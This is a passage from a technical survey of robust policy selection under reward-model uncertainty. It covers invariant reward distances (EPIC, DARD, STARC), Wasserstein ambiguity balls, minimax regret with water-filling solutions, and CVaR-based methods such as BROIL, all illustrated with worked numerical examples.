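| Step | r̂ | 2r̂ + 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward vector | (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) | (2.5, 2.1, 0.9) |
| Subtract the mean | (0.33, 0.13, −0.47) | (0.67, 0.27, −0.93) |
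| Divide by the ℓ2 norm | (0.57, 0.23, −0.79) | (0.57, 0.23, −0.79) |

The distance between them is zero. The vector (0.6, 1.0, 0.2), which belongs to the other half of the divided population, becomes (0, 0.71, −0.71) and is about 0.75 from r̂. The largest possible distance is 2, for a vector that ranks every pair of policies the opposite way.

A STARC distance d between reward functions R₁ and R₂ bounds worst-case regret from above and below. Suppose R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as policy π₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the return under R₁ by at most a constant times d times the range of returns under R₁, the gap between the best and worst policies. They also prove that some such switch lowers it by at least another constant times d times that range. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

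The upper bound has a short derivation for a single choice. Let u₁ and u₂ be the standardised reward vectors. Then

⟨π₁ − π₂, u₁⟩ = ⟨π₁ − π₂, u₁ − u₂⟩ + ⟨π₁ − π₂, u₂⟩ ≤ √2 × d

The last term is at most zero because π₂ scores at least as high under the second reward vector, and two policies are never more than √2 apart under ℓ2. With three options, undoing the normalisation multiplies the bound by at most √(2/3) times the range, so the loss is at most about 1.16d times the range. If the true reward is (0.6, 1.0, 0.2) and the policy always chooses A, the regret is 0.4, which is 50% of the range, and the bound is 87% of the range.

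| Distance | Requires information about transitions | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPIC | No | Yes, relative to the size of the rewards | No |
| DARD | Yes | None proved | No |
| STARC | Yes | Yes, relative to the range of returns | Yes |

Skalse and colleagues argue that the range of policies' returns is the better yardstick, because rewards can be large in an environment where those returns hardly differ. The EPIC bound may then exceed the largest possible loss in return. They also show that the DARD distance can be positive between reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions.

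In tests on small random environments with 49,152 pairs of reward functions, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same ℓ2 norm. Switching that STARC distance to ℓ1 raised its correlation to 0.873. Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was about 0.90, although the exact distance is zero. The estimates still ranked four alternative reward functions in the expected order. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to data that contain few of the possible transitions.

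### Invariant distances as transport costs

No paper seems to have used EPIC, DARD or STARC as the transport cost of a Wasserstein ball, though the search was limited. Most work uses these distances to evaluate reward functions. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) claims to be the first to put EPIC into an optimisation objective, but it does not use a ball of reward distributions. This section therefore derives the consequences of using these distances as transport costs from the definitions.

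The first distance ignores added constants but not differences in scale. The distance from r to r′ is the norm of r′ − r after subtracting whichever constant makes that norm smallest. The vector r̂ + k(1, 1, 1) is at distance zero from r̂ for any k, so it belongs to the ball even at radius zero. A policy π has expected reward ⟨π, r̂⟩ + k under this vector, which falls without limit as k decreases. Every policy therefore has a worst-case value of minus infinity, so worst-case value cannot be used to choose between policies.

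Worst-case regret has no such problem. Adding k to every reward raises the best policy's expected reward and the chosen policy's by the same amount:

Reg(π, r + k) = (max r + k) − (⟨π, r⟩ + k) = Reg(π, r)

Every vector within δ of r̂ under the distance that ignores constants equals a vector in the plain norm ball plus a constant. The worst-case regret is therefore the same over both balls. In the regret formula of Wang and colleagues, the rewards enter only through the difference between two policies, and the entries of that difference sum to zero, so adding a constant to the rewards has no effect. The same holds for shaping in a Markov decision process, because shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

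A regret guarantee from a plain norm ball thus covers more reward functions than the ball contains. If the proxy overrates all three options by 10, the true reward is 30 away under ℓ1, but a regret bound computed with a radius of 0.3 still holds. The radius only has to cover the error that remains after subtracting whichever constant makes that error smallest.

A decision maker who prefers worst-case value can make it insensitive to constants by measuring each policy against a fixed reference policy π₀. The worst-case advantage over the reference is

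⟨π − π₀, r̂⟩ − δ‖π − π₀‖_*

which is finite even when constants are free. With a uniform reference, an ℓ∞ cost and δ = 0.3, the best policy is (0.67, 0.33, 0), and it is guaranteed to beat the reference by about 0.07. The ℓ∞ ball therefore affects the choice here, unlike under ordinary worst-case value.

### Free rescaling

EPIC, DARD and STARC also assign distance zero to reward functions that differ only by a positive scale factor, and this too is a problem for worst-case regret. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 multiplies every policy's regret by 1,000, so an even split between A and B has a regret of 0.1 under r̂ and 100 under 1,000r̂. Always choosing A has zero regret under every rescaled copy, but any policy that is not optimal under r̂ has unbounded worst-case regret, even at radius zero.

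At a positive radius and a finite order, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, including this one. The STARC distance above never exceeds 2, so a share (δ/2)^q of the probability can move to any reward vector, however extreme. With q = 1 and δ = 0.2, a tenth of the probability can move to (0, t, 0). The mean reward vector becomes (0.9, 0.72 + 0.1t, 0.18), so the ex ante regret of always choosing A grows without limit as t increases. Every other policy also has some option that it does not always choose, and the adversary can inflate that option's reward in the same way.

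At order ∞, all the probability must stay within δ of r̂. When δ is below about 0.24, no vector in the ball ranks B above A. Always choosing A then has zero worst-case regret and every other policy has infinite worst-case regret, so minimizing worst-case regret over such a ball never leads to hedging between A and B.

Rescaling one group's rewards within a reward distribution can change which option is best on average. In the divided population, B has the highest mean reward. Multiplying the first group's reward vector, (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), by 10 leaves that group's ranking unchanged, and the STARC distance between the original and rescaled vectors is zero. But the population mean becomes (5.3, 4.5, 1.1), so A is now best. Adding a constant to one group's rewards cannot change the best option, because it shifts the mean reward of every option equally.

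The decision maker can restore a finite guarantee by normalising, which means dividing the regret under each reward vector by that vector's range before taking the expectation. By the STARC bound for a single choice, always choosing A has an expected normalised regret of at most 1.16 times the average distance from r̂. That average is at most the radius δ at every order, so a radius of 0.3 guarantees an expected loss of at most about 35% of the range. But normalised regret is not linear in the rewards, so the mean-reward reduction no longer applies and finding the worst case becomes a harder, nonconvex search. Normalisation also gives every user's preferences the same range, which is a substantive choice about how to weigh people against each other.

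When rewards are learned from comparisons with a known noise level, the data determine the reward's scale, so there is little reason to use a distance that ignores rescaling. The data do not determine additive constants, but these do not affect regret. A plain norm combined with worst-case regret therefore provides the invariance needed here and keeps the mean-reward reduction.

### Baheri's account of reward ambiguity

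*Understanding Reward Ambiguity Through Optimal Transport Theory in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baheri, 2023) measures reward ambiguity by the average Wasserstein distance between pairs of reward functions that explain an expert's behaviour. It also proposes representing the set of these functions by a centroid, the reward function with the smallest total distance to the others. It does not build an ambiguity ball or derive a robust policy.

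The paper contains four theorems and no experiments, and Baheri calls empirical validation a crucial next step. One theorem gives conditions under which the centroid exists and is unique. Another states that the inferred reward function converges to the true one as demonstrations accumulate. To prove this, Baheri infers that two reward functions are equal because their expected rewards are equal, which does not follow. For example, an expert who always chooses A has the same expected reward under (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.1, 0.9). Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that even unlimited demonstrations by an optimal expert cannot rule out any reward function with the same optimal actions. The theorem would need an additional assumption that singles out the true reward function.

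A third theorem bounds how much noise in the demonstrations can change the inferred reward, but the proof assumes such a bound and does not show that the bound shrinks with the noise. According to the last theorem, ambiguity grows with the number of state-action pairs. The argument is informal, and distances under a plain norm tend to grow with the number of entries anyway.

The proofs also compute the Wasserstein distance between two reward functions as an L_p distance, from the difference at each state-action pair. As with two point masses, there is no real transport problem to solve, so the measure of ambiguity depends entirely on the underlying metric. Under ℓ1, the two reward vectors above are 1.4 apart. Including a third vector, (2.0, 1.8, 1.2), which is the first with 1 added to each entry, raises the average pairwise distance to about 2.5, although the third vector ranks every policy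 exactly as the first does. If the comparison ignored added constants and counted equivalent vectors once, the ambiguity would stay at 1.4.

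## Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

Adding a constant to every reward changes a policy's worst-case value but not its worst-case regret. The two objectives can also lead to different policies. A decision maker who maximises worst-case value may give up reward to protect against losses that every policy would share, which regret excludes.

### Losses that every policy shares

Suppose the true reward vector in the three-option example is either the estimate, (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), or (0.1, 0.2, 0.1), because the reward model may have overrated everything. Always choosing B has the highest worst-case value, 0.2. Compared with always choosing A, it earns 0.2 less under the first vector and 0.1 more under the second. No policy could avoid the low reward under the second vector, where even the best one earns only 0.2. Always choosing A has a lower worst-case regret than always choosing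 B, 0.1 against 0.2. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret, about 0.07, chooses A two thirds of the time and B otherwise.

In the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.5 around r̂, A's reward can fall by 0.5, in which case always choosing A earns only 0.5. The best policy for the new vector, (0.5, 0.8, 0.2), earns 0.8, so the regret is 0.3, and no policy could have avoided the other 0.2 of the loss. Regret also counts missed gains. The even split between A and B has the highest worst-case value in this ball, but if A's true reward is 1.5, it earns 1.15, while always choosing A would have earned 1.5. Worst-case value does not count this missed gain because the even split still earns more than it would under r̂.

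| Policy | Estimated reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The policy (0.7, 0.3, 0) has the lowest worst-case regret of all policies, as derived below. The even split has higher worst-case regret than not hedging.

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, find the same pattern for a seller who buys newspapers at 0.1 each and sells them at 2. Estimated demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the Wasserstein ball has order 2 and radius 10. A seller who trusts the estimate orders about 117 papers. Maximising worst-case profit cuts the order to 112, which adds only 0.21 to a worst-case profit of 167.36 but raises worst-case regret from 6.04 to 8.79. Minimising worst-case regret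 increases the order to 125, because unsold papers cost the seller much less than missed sales. This lowers worst-case regret to 3.07, while worst-case profit is 0.81 lower than when the seller trusts the estimate.

Critics of regret object that it can make a decision maker bolder as the ambiguity grows, as it does with this seller. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that whether the decision maker becomes bolder or more cautious should depend on the payoffs. When they raise the wholesale price, the order with the lowest worst-case regret can shrink as the radius grows.

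Regret is the wrong objective if the reward itself must not fall too low. If an expected reward below 0.6 would be a disaster, the even split is the only safe policy in the table, because (0.7, 0.3, 0) could earn as little as 0.59.

### From Savage to distributionally robust regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret, the rule of minimising worst-case regret, in the early 1950s for decisions where the probabilities of the possible states of the world are unknown. Its use for unknown preferences came much later. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes minimax regret as recently proposed for making choices on behalf of a user whose utility function is only partly specified.

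Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the rule to sequential decisions. They note that Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it. Their starting point is a set of reward vectors consistent with what a user has said or done. With x and y for occupancy vectors, they solve

min over x, max over r in the set, max over y of ⟨y − x, r⟩

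If the resulting policy has a worst-case regret of 0.2, no other policy can beat it by more than 0.2, whichever reward vector in the set is the true one.

Regan and Boutilier also use the solution to decide what to ask the user next. They ask whether the reward of one state-action pair is at least some number b, and each answer raises the lower bound on that reward or lowers the upper bound. They focus on the rewards that could still cause high regret. In their experiments, this produced near-optimal policies while much of the reward function remained imprecise.

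A standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose the decision maker has to pick a single option, and the reward vector is again either (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) or (0.1, 0.2, 0.1). A has the lowest worst-case regret, 0.1. Now add a fourth option with a reward of 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A's worst-case regret rises to 0.4 and B's only to 0.3, so the decision maker switches from A to B, even though the new option has a worst-case regret of 1.0 and is not chosen. Worst-case value avoids this problem because it does not depend on what other options are available.

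Work on sets of distributions, rather than sets of rewards, is more recent. Wang and colleagues list four works on distributionally robust regret. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) study machine learning when the data distribution changes, and Cho and Yang (2024) use Wasserstein ambiguity. Bitar's *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) treats linear objectives with uncertain coefficients, as in the reward problem, but uses ex post regret. Fiechtner and Blanchet study ex ante regret for more general losses. Wang and colleagues apply ex ante regret to learned rewards.

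### Why worst-case regret is usually hard to compute

The adversary picks only the reward vector r for worst-case value, but also picks the rival policy y for worst-case regret. The regret objective contains the product of y and r, and problems of this form can have many local maxima that are not the worst case.

Regan and Boutilier deal with this by alternating between two problems. A linear program finds the best policy against a short list of reward vectors, then a mixed-integer program searches for the reward vector that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the list. The procedure ends when the search finds no reward vector that gives the policy more regret than those already on the list. It needs few rounds, but each search is slow because it has an integer variable for every state-action pair. Relaxing the integer variables makes the search faster, but the procedure then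 yields only a lower bound on the minimax regret. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) instead builds on the approach of computing every policy that is optimal for some reward function, and gives a faster way to do so.

Bitar cites a proof that minimising worst-case regret is strongly NP-hard for linear problems in which each coefficient can vary within its own interval, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that even evaluating the worst-case regret of a given decision is NP-hard when the loss is the maximum of several linear functions and the ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of order 1 with an ℓ1 cost. The worst-case loss is easy to compute in the same setting.

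The difficulty largely disappears when the feasible decisions are mixtures of a short list of points, a case that Bitar identifies as tractable for ex post regret. Choosing among n options is such a case, because every policy is a mixture of the n policies that each always choose a single option.

### A closed form for ex ante regret

Ex ante regret depends on a reward distribution only through its mean, so the adversary's choice reduces to an error v with ‖v‖ ≤ δ. The worst-case regret of a policy π is

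Ψ(π) = max over v and β of ⟨β − π, r̂ + v⟩

where β ranges over all policies. For a fixed rival β, the worst error adds δ‖β − π‖_* by the definition of the dual norm, which leaves

Ψ(π) = max over β of { ⟨β − π, r̂⟩ + δ‖β − π‖_* }

The expression in braces is convex in β, and a convex function on the set of policies reaches its maximum at a corner, where β always chooses a single option. Let eᵢ be the policy that always chooses option i. Wang and colleagues thus obtain

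Ψ(π) = max over i of { r̂ᵢ − ⟨π, r̂⟩ + δ‖eᵢ − π‖_* }

The search over all rivals has become a comparison of n numbers.

Under the ℓ1 cost, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of eᵢ − π. The entry for option i is 1 − πᵢ. No other entry can be larger in size, because the other probabilities sum to 1 − πᵢ. The formula becomes

Ψ(π) = δ + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − ⟨π, r̂⟩

The adversary can use its whole budget to raise the reward of the option with the largest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ, which has a high estimate but is rarely chosen by the policy. For worst-case value, the ℓ1 adversary instead lowers the reward of the option that the policy chooses most.

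For the policy (0.7, 0.3, 0) at δ = 0.5, the three indices r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.2, so the worst-case regret is 0.5 + 0.65 − 0.94 = 0.21. The adversary can cause this regret either by raising A to 1.5, where the policy earns 1.29, or by raising B to 1.3, where it earns 1.09. Fiechtner and Blanchet observe the same balance in the newspaper problem, where the best order is too large in one worst case and too small in another.

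### The water-filling policy

To minimise the worst-case regret under ℓ1, suppose the decision maker wants to keep every index r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ at or below some level t. Any option with an estimate above t then needs a probability of at least

πᵢ = (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ

and the others need none. These minimum probabilities have to sum to at most one, which puts a floor t₀ under the level:

Σ max(r̂ᵢ − t₀, 0) = δ

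Any probability left over goes to the option with the highest estimate. Wang and colleagues call this solution water-filling.

In the three-option example with δ = 0.5, the condition (1.0 − t₀) + (0.8 − t₀) = 0.5 gives t₀ = 0.65. B gets 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 and A gets the remaining 0.7. This t₀ is also the highest worst-case value achievable over this ball.

The lowest feasible level t is not always the best. Lowering t by a small amount h reduces the first part of the regret by h, but it also moves h/δ of probability from the top option to each other option above the level. Each of these shifts adds h/δ times the gap between the two options' estimates to the regret. Lowering t therefore reduces the total regret only while these gaps sum to less than δ.

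Consider four options with estimates (1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and a radius of 1.0. The floor t₀ is 0.15, but going below 0.2 would mean hedging with three poor options whose gaps sum to 2.4. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret, 0.2, always chooses the first option. The uniform policy has the highest worst-case value. It guarantees 0.15, while always choosing the first option guarantees 0, but it reduces the estimated reward from 1.0 to 0.4 and has a worst-case regret of 1.35.

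The three-option policies change with the radius as follows.

| Radius | Lowest worst-case regret | Highest worst-case value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| 10 | (0.37, 0.35, 0.29) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

At a radius of 0.1, always choosing A has no regret, because an error that small cannot close the gap of 0.2 between A and B. B and C enter at radii of 0.2 and 1.4, the same as under worst-case value, but gradually instead of in jumps.

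Once every option has positive probability, the regret policy is

πᵢ = 1/n + (r̂ᵢ − average estimate)/δ

so it keeps favouring the better options as it approaches uniformity. Wang and colleagues say that this formula applies whenever δ exceeds the summed gaps between each estimate and the lowest one. In the four-option example, those gaps sum to only 0.8, yet the best policy at a radius of 1.0 still puts everything on the first option. The formula needs a radius above 2.4 there.

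Water-filling also weakens the objection about irrelevant options. Adding an option whose estimate is below the final level changes neither the policy nor its worst-case regret, so only options with estimates high enough to make them plausible rivals can matter.

### Why ℓ∞ acts like ℓ1 with twice the radius

Unlike under worst-case value, an ℓ∞ ball does affect the choice under worst-case regret. The dual norm is now ℓ1, and eᵢ − π has one entry of 1 − πᵢ and others whose sizes also sum to 1 − πᵢ. Hence

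‖eᵢ − π‖₁ = 2(1 − πᵢ)

which is twice the value under an ℓ1 cost. An ℓ∞ ball of radius δ therefore gives every policy the same worst-case regret as an ℓ1 ball of radius 2δ.

Regret depends on the differences between rewards. With an ℓ1 budget of δ, the adversary can change the gap between two options by δ. Under ℓ∞, it can raise one option's reward by δ and lower all the others by δ, which changes the gap between that option and each of the others by 2δ. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, the best policy is again (0.7, 0.3, 0). One worst-case reward vector is (0.75, 1.05, −0.05), under which this policy earns 0.84 and has a regret of 0.21.

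Wang and colleagues prove that, with three or more options, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are the only ℓp costs for which the term ‖eᵢ − π‖_* depends on πᵢ alone. For other values of p, it also depends on how the policy divides the remaining probability among the other options. The problem is still a convex program with n constraints, which is easy to solve for three options but not when the options are all possible responses of a language model.

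The transport cost also affects how much the optimal policies for the two objectives differ. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret is about (0.64, 0.36, 0), almost the same as the policy with the highest worst-case value, (0.65, 0.35, 0). The wide gap between (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) is specific to the ℓ1 cost.

### Regret over many states

In a Markov decision process, the corners are the policies that always take the same action in each state. With 10 states and 3 actions there are already 59,049 of them, so comparing the corners one by one quickly becomes impractical. For a single ℓ1 ball around the whole reward vector, this is unnecessary. The dual norm is the largest absolute entry of y − x, so the adversary needs to change the reward of only one state-action pair, up or down by δ. (Bitar uses the same property of the ℓ∞ norm for ex post regret.)

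Let M⁺(j) be the best possible return when the reward of pair j is δ higher than estimated, and M⁻(j) the best return when it is δ lower. Each is the solution of an ordinary decision process. The worst-case regret of x is the largest of the numbers

M⁺(j) − δxⱼ − ⟨x, r̂⟩ and M⁻(j) + δxⱼ − ⟨x, r̂⟩

over all pairs j. Every one of them is linear in x, so a linear program finds the best policy.

In the machine example, A earns the most per step but damages the machine. The results for δ = 0.5 are as follows.

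| Policy while the machine works | Estimated return | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always B | 8.00 | 3.00 | 2.26 |
| A 13%, B 87% | 7.38 | 3.51 | 1.75 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 6.21 | 4.48 | 5.07 |

The even split has the highest worst-case return, but if B's reward is 1.3, the even split returns 7.93 while always choosing B would return 13. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret chooses A only 13% of the time. This shortcut does not work for general reward sets, such as those that Regan and Boutilier build from a user's answers.

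### When the proxy ranks the options correctly

Reward models learn from comparisons, so their rankings may be more reliable than their numerical values. Suppose the estimated rewards are all different and rank the options in the same order as the true rewards, even if the two sets of values are far apart. Wang and colleagues prove that, under an ℓ1 cost and at the same radius, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret then earns at least as much true reward as the policy with the highest worst-case value.

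The proof compares how much probability each policy gives to the top-ranked options. The value policy splits its probability equally among the top m options, while the regret policy gives non-increasing probabilities to the top k. The value policy includes every option for which δ exceeds the summed gaps between that option and those ranked above it. The regret policy includes only options that meet this condition, so k is at most m. For any j up to k, the top j options therefore get at least j/k of the probability under the regret policy and exactly j/m under the value policy.

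In the three-option example, write the true rewards as (a, b, c). The advantage of the regret policy in true reward is then

(difference in probability of A) × (a − b) + (difference in probability of A or B) × (b − c)

If the ranking is correct, no term can be negative. At δ = 0.5 the first difference is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the second is zero, so the regret policy earns 0.2(a − b) more. If the true rewards are (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), the advantage is 0.02. The true rewards do not have to lie inside the ball for this to hold.

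This is weaker support for regret than it may seem. If the ranking is correct, always choosing A earns more than either robust policy, so hedging is unnecessary. The theorem shows that the regret policy hedges less at a given radius, which helps in any such case. A decision maker can also arrive at always choosing A by keeping worst-case value as the objective and reducing the radius to 0.2 or less.

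Hedging is useful when the estimated ranking may be wrong. Suppose the true rewards are (0.6, 0.9, 0.2). This vector is just inside the ball, at an ℓ1 distance of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 from the estimate, but it makes B the best option.

| Policy | True reward | Actual regret | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

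The value policy earns 0.06 more than the regret policy. The regret guarantee still holds, since the regret policy loses exactly 0.21, the most the guarantee allows. A worst-case guarantee does not imply that a policy does better in every case.

At this radius, the two robust policies differ in true reward by 0.2(a − b), so which one is better depends only on whether A is really better than B. As section 1 showed, the comparison between A and B also takes the most data to settle.

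### Two bounds based on data coverage

Wang and colleagues also compare the objectives when the reward model's errors depend on its training data. They use the weighted ℓ1 cost from section 3, in which μᵢ is the share of the data that covers response i. They assume that the weighted error Σ μᵢ|vᵢ| is at most ε on average over prompts. Only policies within a fixed distance of the initial policy are permitted, and π* is the permitted policy with the highest true reward.

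For worst-case value, the relevant quantity is the absolute exposure of a policy,

C(π) = max over i of πᵢ/μᵢ

which is the dual norm of this cost. With many prompts, it is the largest ratio on any prompt, so one badly covered prompt can determine it. No permitted error can change the expected reward of π by more than εC(π). The policy with the highest worst-case value has a true reward at least equal to its worst-case value, which is at least the worst-case value of π*. That in turn is at least the estimated reward of π* minus εC(π*). The true reward of π* is at most its estimated reward plus εC(π*). The value policy therefore falls short of π* by at most

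2ε C(π*)

For regret, errors matter only through the difference between two policies. The relative exposure of a rival β and the policy π* is

C(β, π*) = max over i of |βᵢ − π*ᵢ|/μᵢ

Because π* is truly at least as good as β, the estimated lead of β over π* can be at most εC(β, π*). The adversary can add at most the same amount again. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret therefore falls short of π* by at most

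2ε × the largest C(β, π*)

where β ranges over the permitted policies that are optimal for some reward function within the error limit.

The regret bound is much smaller than the value bound when all the permitted policies have nearly the same exposure. Suppose the data cover the three options in shares of (0.10, 0.45, 0.45), the initial policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and no probability may change by more than 0.05. Every permitted policy then chooses A at least 45% of the time, so its absolute exposure is at least 4.5 and the value bound is at least 9ε. Two permitted policies differ by at most 0.1 on any option, so their relative exposure is at most 1 and the regret bound is at most 2ε. An error in A's reward affects all the permitted policies almost equally, so most of it cancels when they are compared.

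With no limit on the policy, the order can reverse, making the value bound the tighter one. With the same data shares and true rewards of (0.6, 0.9, 0.2), the weighted error is 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.085, which is within ε = 0.1. The best policy always chooses B, which the data cover well, and its absolute exposure is 1/0.45, or about 2.2. But always choosing A is optimal under the estimate, so it counts as a rival, and the best policy's relative exposure is 1/0.10 = 10. The value bound is about 0.44 and the regret bound is 2.0. The regret bound is uninformative here because the true rewards range from 0.2 to 0.9, so no policy can fall short by more than 0.7.

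Wang and colleagues present the absolute bound as a looser version of the relative one. The triangle inequality gives

C(β, π*) ≤ C(β) + C(π*)

and the relative exposure may indeed be much smaller than this sum. But the value bound contains only C(π*), not the sum, so the inequality does not make the regret bound the smaller of the two. Both are also upper limits on a loss, and a policy with the smaller limit can still earn less.

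## When the spread of rewards matters as well as the mean

The mean-reward reduction holds because expected reward is linear in the reward vector. It fails for ex post regret and for objectives that depend on how bad the reward could be, such as a quantile or the average of the worst outcomes. Bounds on the rewards may also restrict which means are attainable. In these cases, the order of the Wasserstein distance and the spread of the distribution at the centre of the ambiguity set can affect the guarantee, and often the policy.

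### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. An outcome is a reward vector R drawn from the reward distribution, and the policy's reward is ⟨π, R⟩, which averages over the policy's random choices. If the distribution describes a population of users, CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average reward of the 10% of users the policy serves worst.

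Section 2 compared two distributions that both give the policy of always choosing A an expected reward of 0.7. One lowers A's reward to 0.7 for certain, and the other lowers it to −2.0 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the policy's CVaR is 0.7 under the first and −2.0 under the second.

To find the worst CVaR over a ball, pair each reward vector R drawn from P with its partner R₀ from the centre, and let D = R − R₀ be the move between them. Over the worst fraction α of outcomes under P, the policy's average reward is the average of ⟨π, R₀⟩ plus the average of ⟨π, D⟩. The first part is at least the CVaR under the centre, because no other choice of a fraction α has a lower average there. The second part is at least −‖π‖_* times the average length of the moves. At most, these moves use the whole budget, so

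α × (average of ‖D‖^q over the worst fraction) ≤ δ^q

By Jensen's inequality, their average length is then at most δα^(−1/q). The adversary reaches this limit by leaving all other outcomes alone and moving each outcome in the worst fraction by exactly that length, directly against the policy. Hence

worst-case CVaR = CVaR under the centre − δ α^(−1/q) ‖π‖_*

The same result holds for portfolios in finance. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) gives the penalty for order 1 as the radius times the dual norm of the portfolio weights, divided by α. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the penalty scales with the radius and a norm for finite orders above 1. *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) also covers order ∞.

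At α = 1 the multiplier α^(−1/q) is 1 for every order, so the penalty is the same as for expected reward. At α = 0.1 the multiplier depends heavily on the order. The table uses the three-option example with a point mass on r̂, an ℓ1 cost and a radius of 0.15.

| Order | Multiplier | Radius × multiplier | Best policy | Worst-case CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q = 1 | 10 | 1.5 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.17 |
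| q = 2 | about 3.2 | 0.47 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.66 |
| q = ∞ | 1 | 0.15 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.85 |

A decision maker who maximised worst-case expected reward at this radius would choose A, whatever the order. With a point-mass centre, though, switching to CVaR only enlarges the radius. Keeping expected reward as the objective and using a radius of 1.5 gives the same policy as in the first row.

When the centre of the ball has some spread, CVaR responds to disagreement within the ensemble. In section 2, both reward models in the first pair give (0.8, 0.9, 0.2), while those in the second give (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 1.0, 0.2). At α = 0.5, with an order-1 ball of radius 0.04 and an ℓ1 cost, the best policy for the first pair always chooses B and guarantees 0.82. For the second pair, always choosing B guarantees only 0.72, and the best policy, (1/3, 2/3, 0), guarantees 0.81.

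The radius also has to be larger for a CVaR guarantee, because it must cover both the error in the users' average reward and the disagreement between users. In section 2, a ball of radius 0.3 around r̂ gave a valid bound on expected reward for a population split between (2.0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.0, 0.8, 0.2). For CVaR at α = 0.5 and order 1, the same ball gives a lower bound of 1.0 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4 for always choosing A, but the worse-off half of the users gets a reward of 0.

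Limits on the rewards can make the worst case less severe. In the first row of the table, always choosing A has a worst-case CVaR of −0.5, but if no reward can be negative, the CVaR can't be negative either. With that limit and a radius of 0.2, the adversary can set all three rewards to zero in the worst tenth of outcomes, because this takes 0.1 × (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.2. Every policy then has a worst-case CVaR of zero, so this objective can't be used to rank them.

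### Imitation with a distribution over rewards

CVaR is also useful without a ball when the decision maker has a full distribution over reward functions and trusts it. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply it to an agent that learns from demonstrations. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning provides a posterior, a distribution over the reward functions that could explain the demonstrations. Their method, called BROIL, maximises

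w × (expected return) + (1 − w) × (CVaR of the return)

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Setting w = 1 gives the best policy for the mean reward, and w = 0 considers only the worst outcomes.

If the posterior consists of N equally likely samples R₁, …, R_N, the CVaR of an occupancy vector x is

max over σ of { σ − (1/(αN)) Σ max(σ − ⟨x, R_k⟩, 0) }

This keeps the whole problem a linear program, because a new variable with two linear constraints can replace each inner maximum. (Brown and colleagues define α the other way round, so their 0.95 means the worst 5% of outcomes.)

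Their first case study is a factory machine with four stages of ageing. At each stage the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but the prior allows rare, very high costs that become more likely as the machine ages. Using 2,000 sampled reward functions, Brown and colleagues found that the policy that maximises the mean reward never replaces parts. The policy that maximises only the CVaR of the worst 1% sometimes replaces them in the second and third stages and always does in the fourth. Policies that gave some weight to both objectives had slightly lower expected returns but much better worst outcomes.

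The second case is a grid of white and red cells, with a demonstration that stays on white cells and so doesn't show how bad red cells are. At w = 0, the CVaR policy takes a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells may be penalized too and a detour crosses more of them. If return is instead measured relative to the demonstrator's, the policy avoids red cells entirely. This relative return resembles regret, but its comparison policy is fixed, so it is linear in the reward and its expectation depends only on the mean reward.

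Both variants produced better distributions of returns than two earlier imitation methods. Brown and colleagues evaluated all the policies on the same posterior that BROIL optimises, however, so the comparison cannot reveal errors in the posterior. An order-1 ball around the posterior would allow for such errors. By the CVaR formula, it subtracts

δ (w + (1 − w)/α) ‖x‖_*

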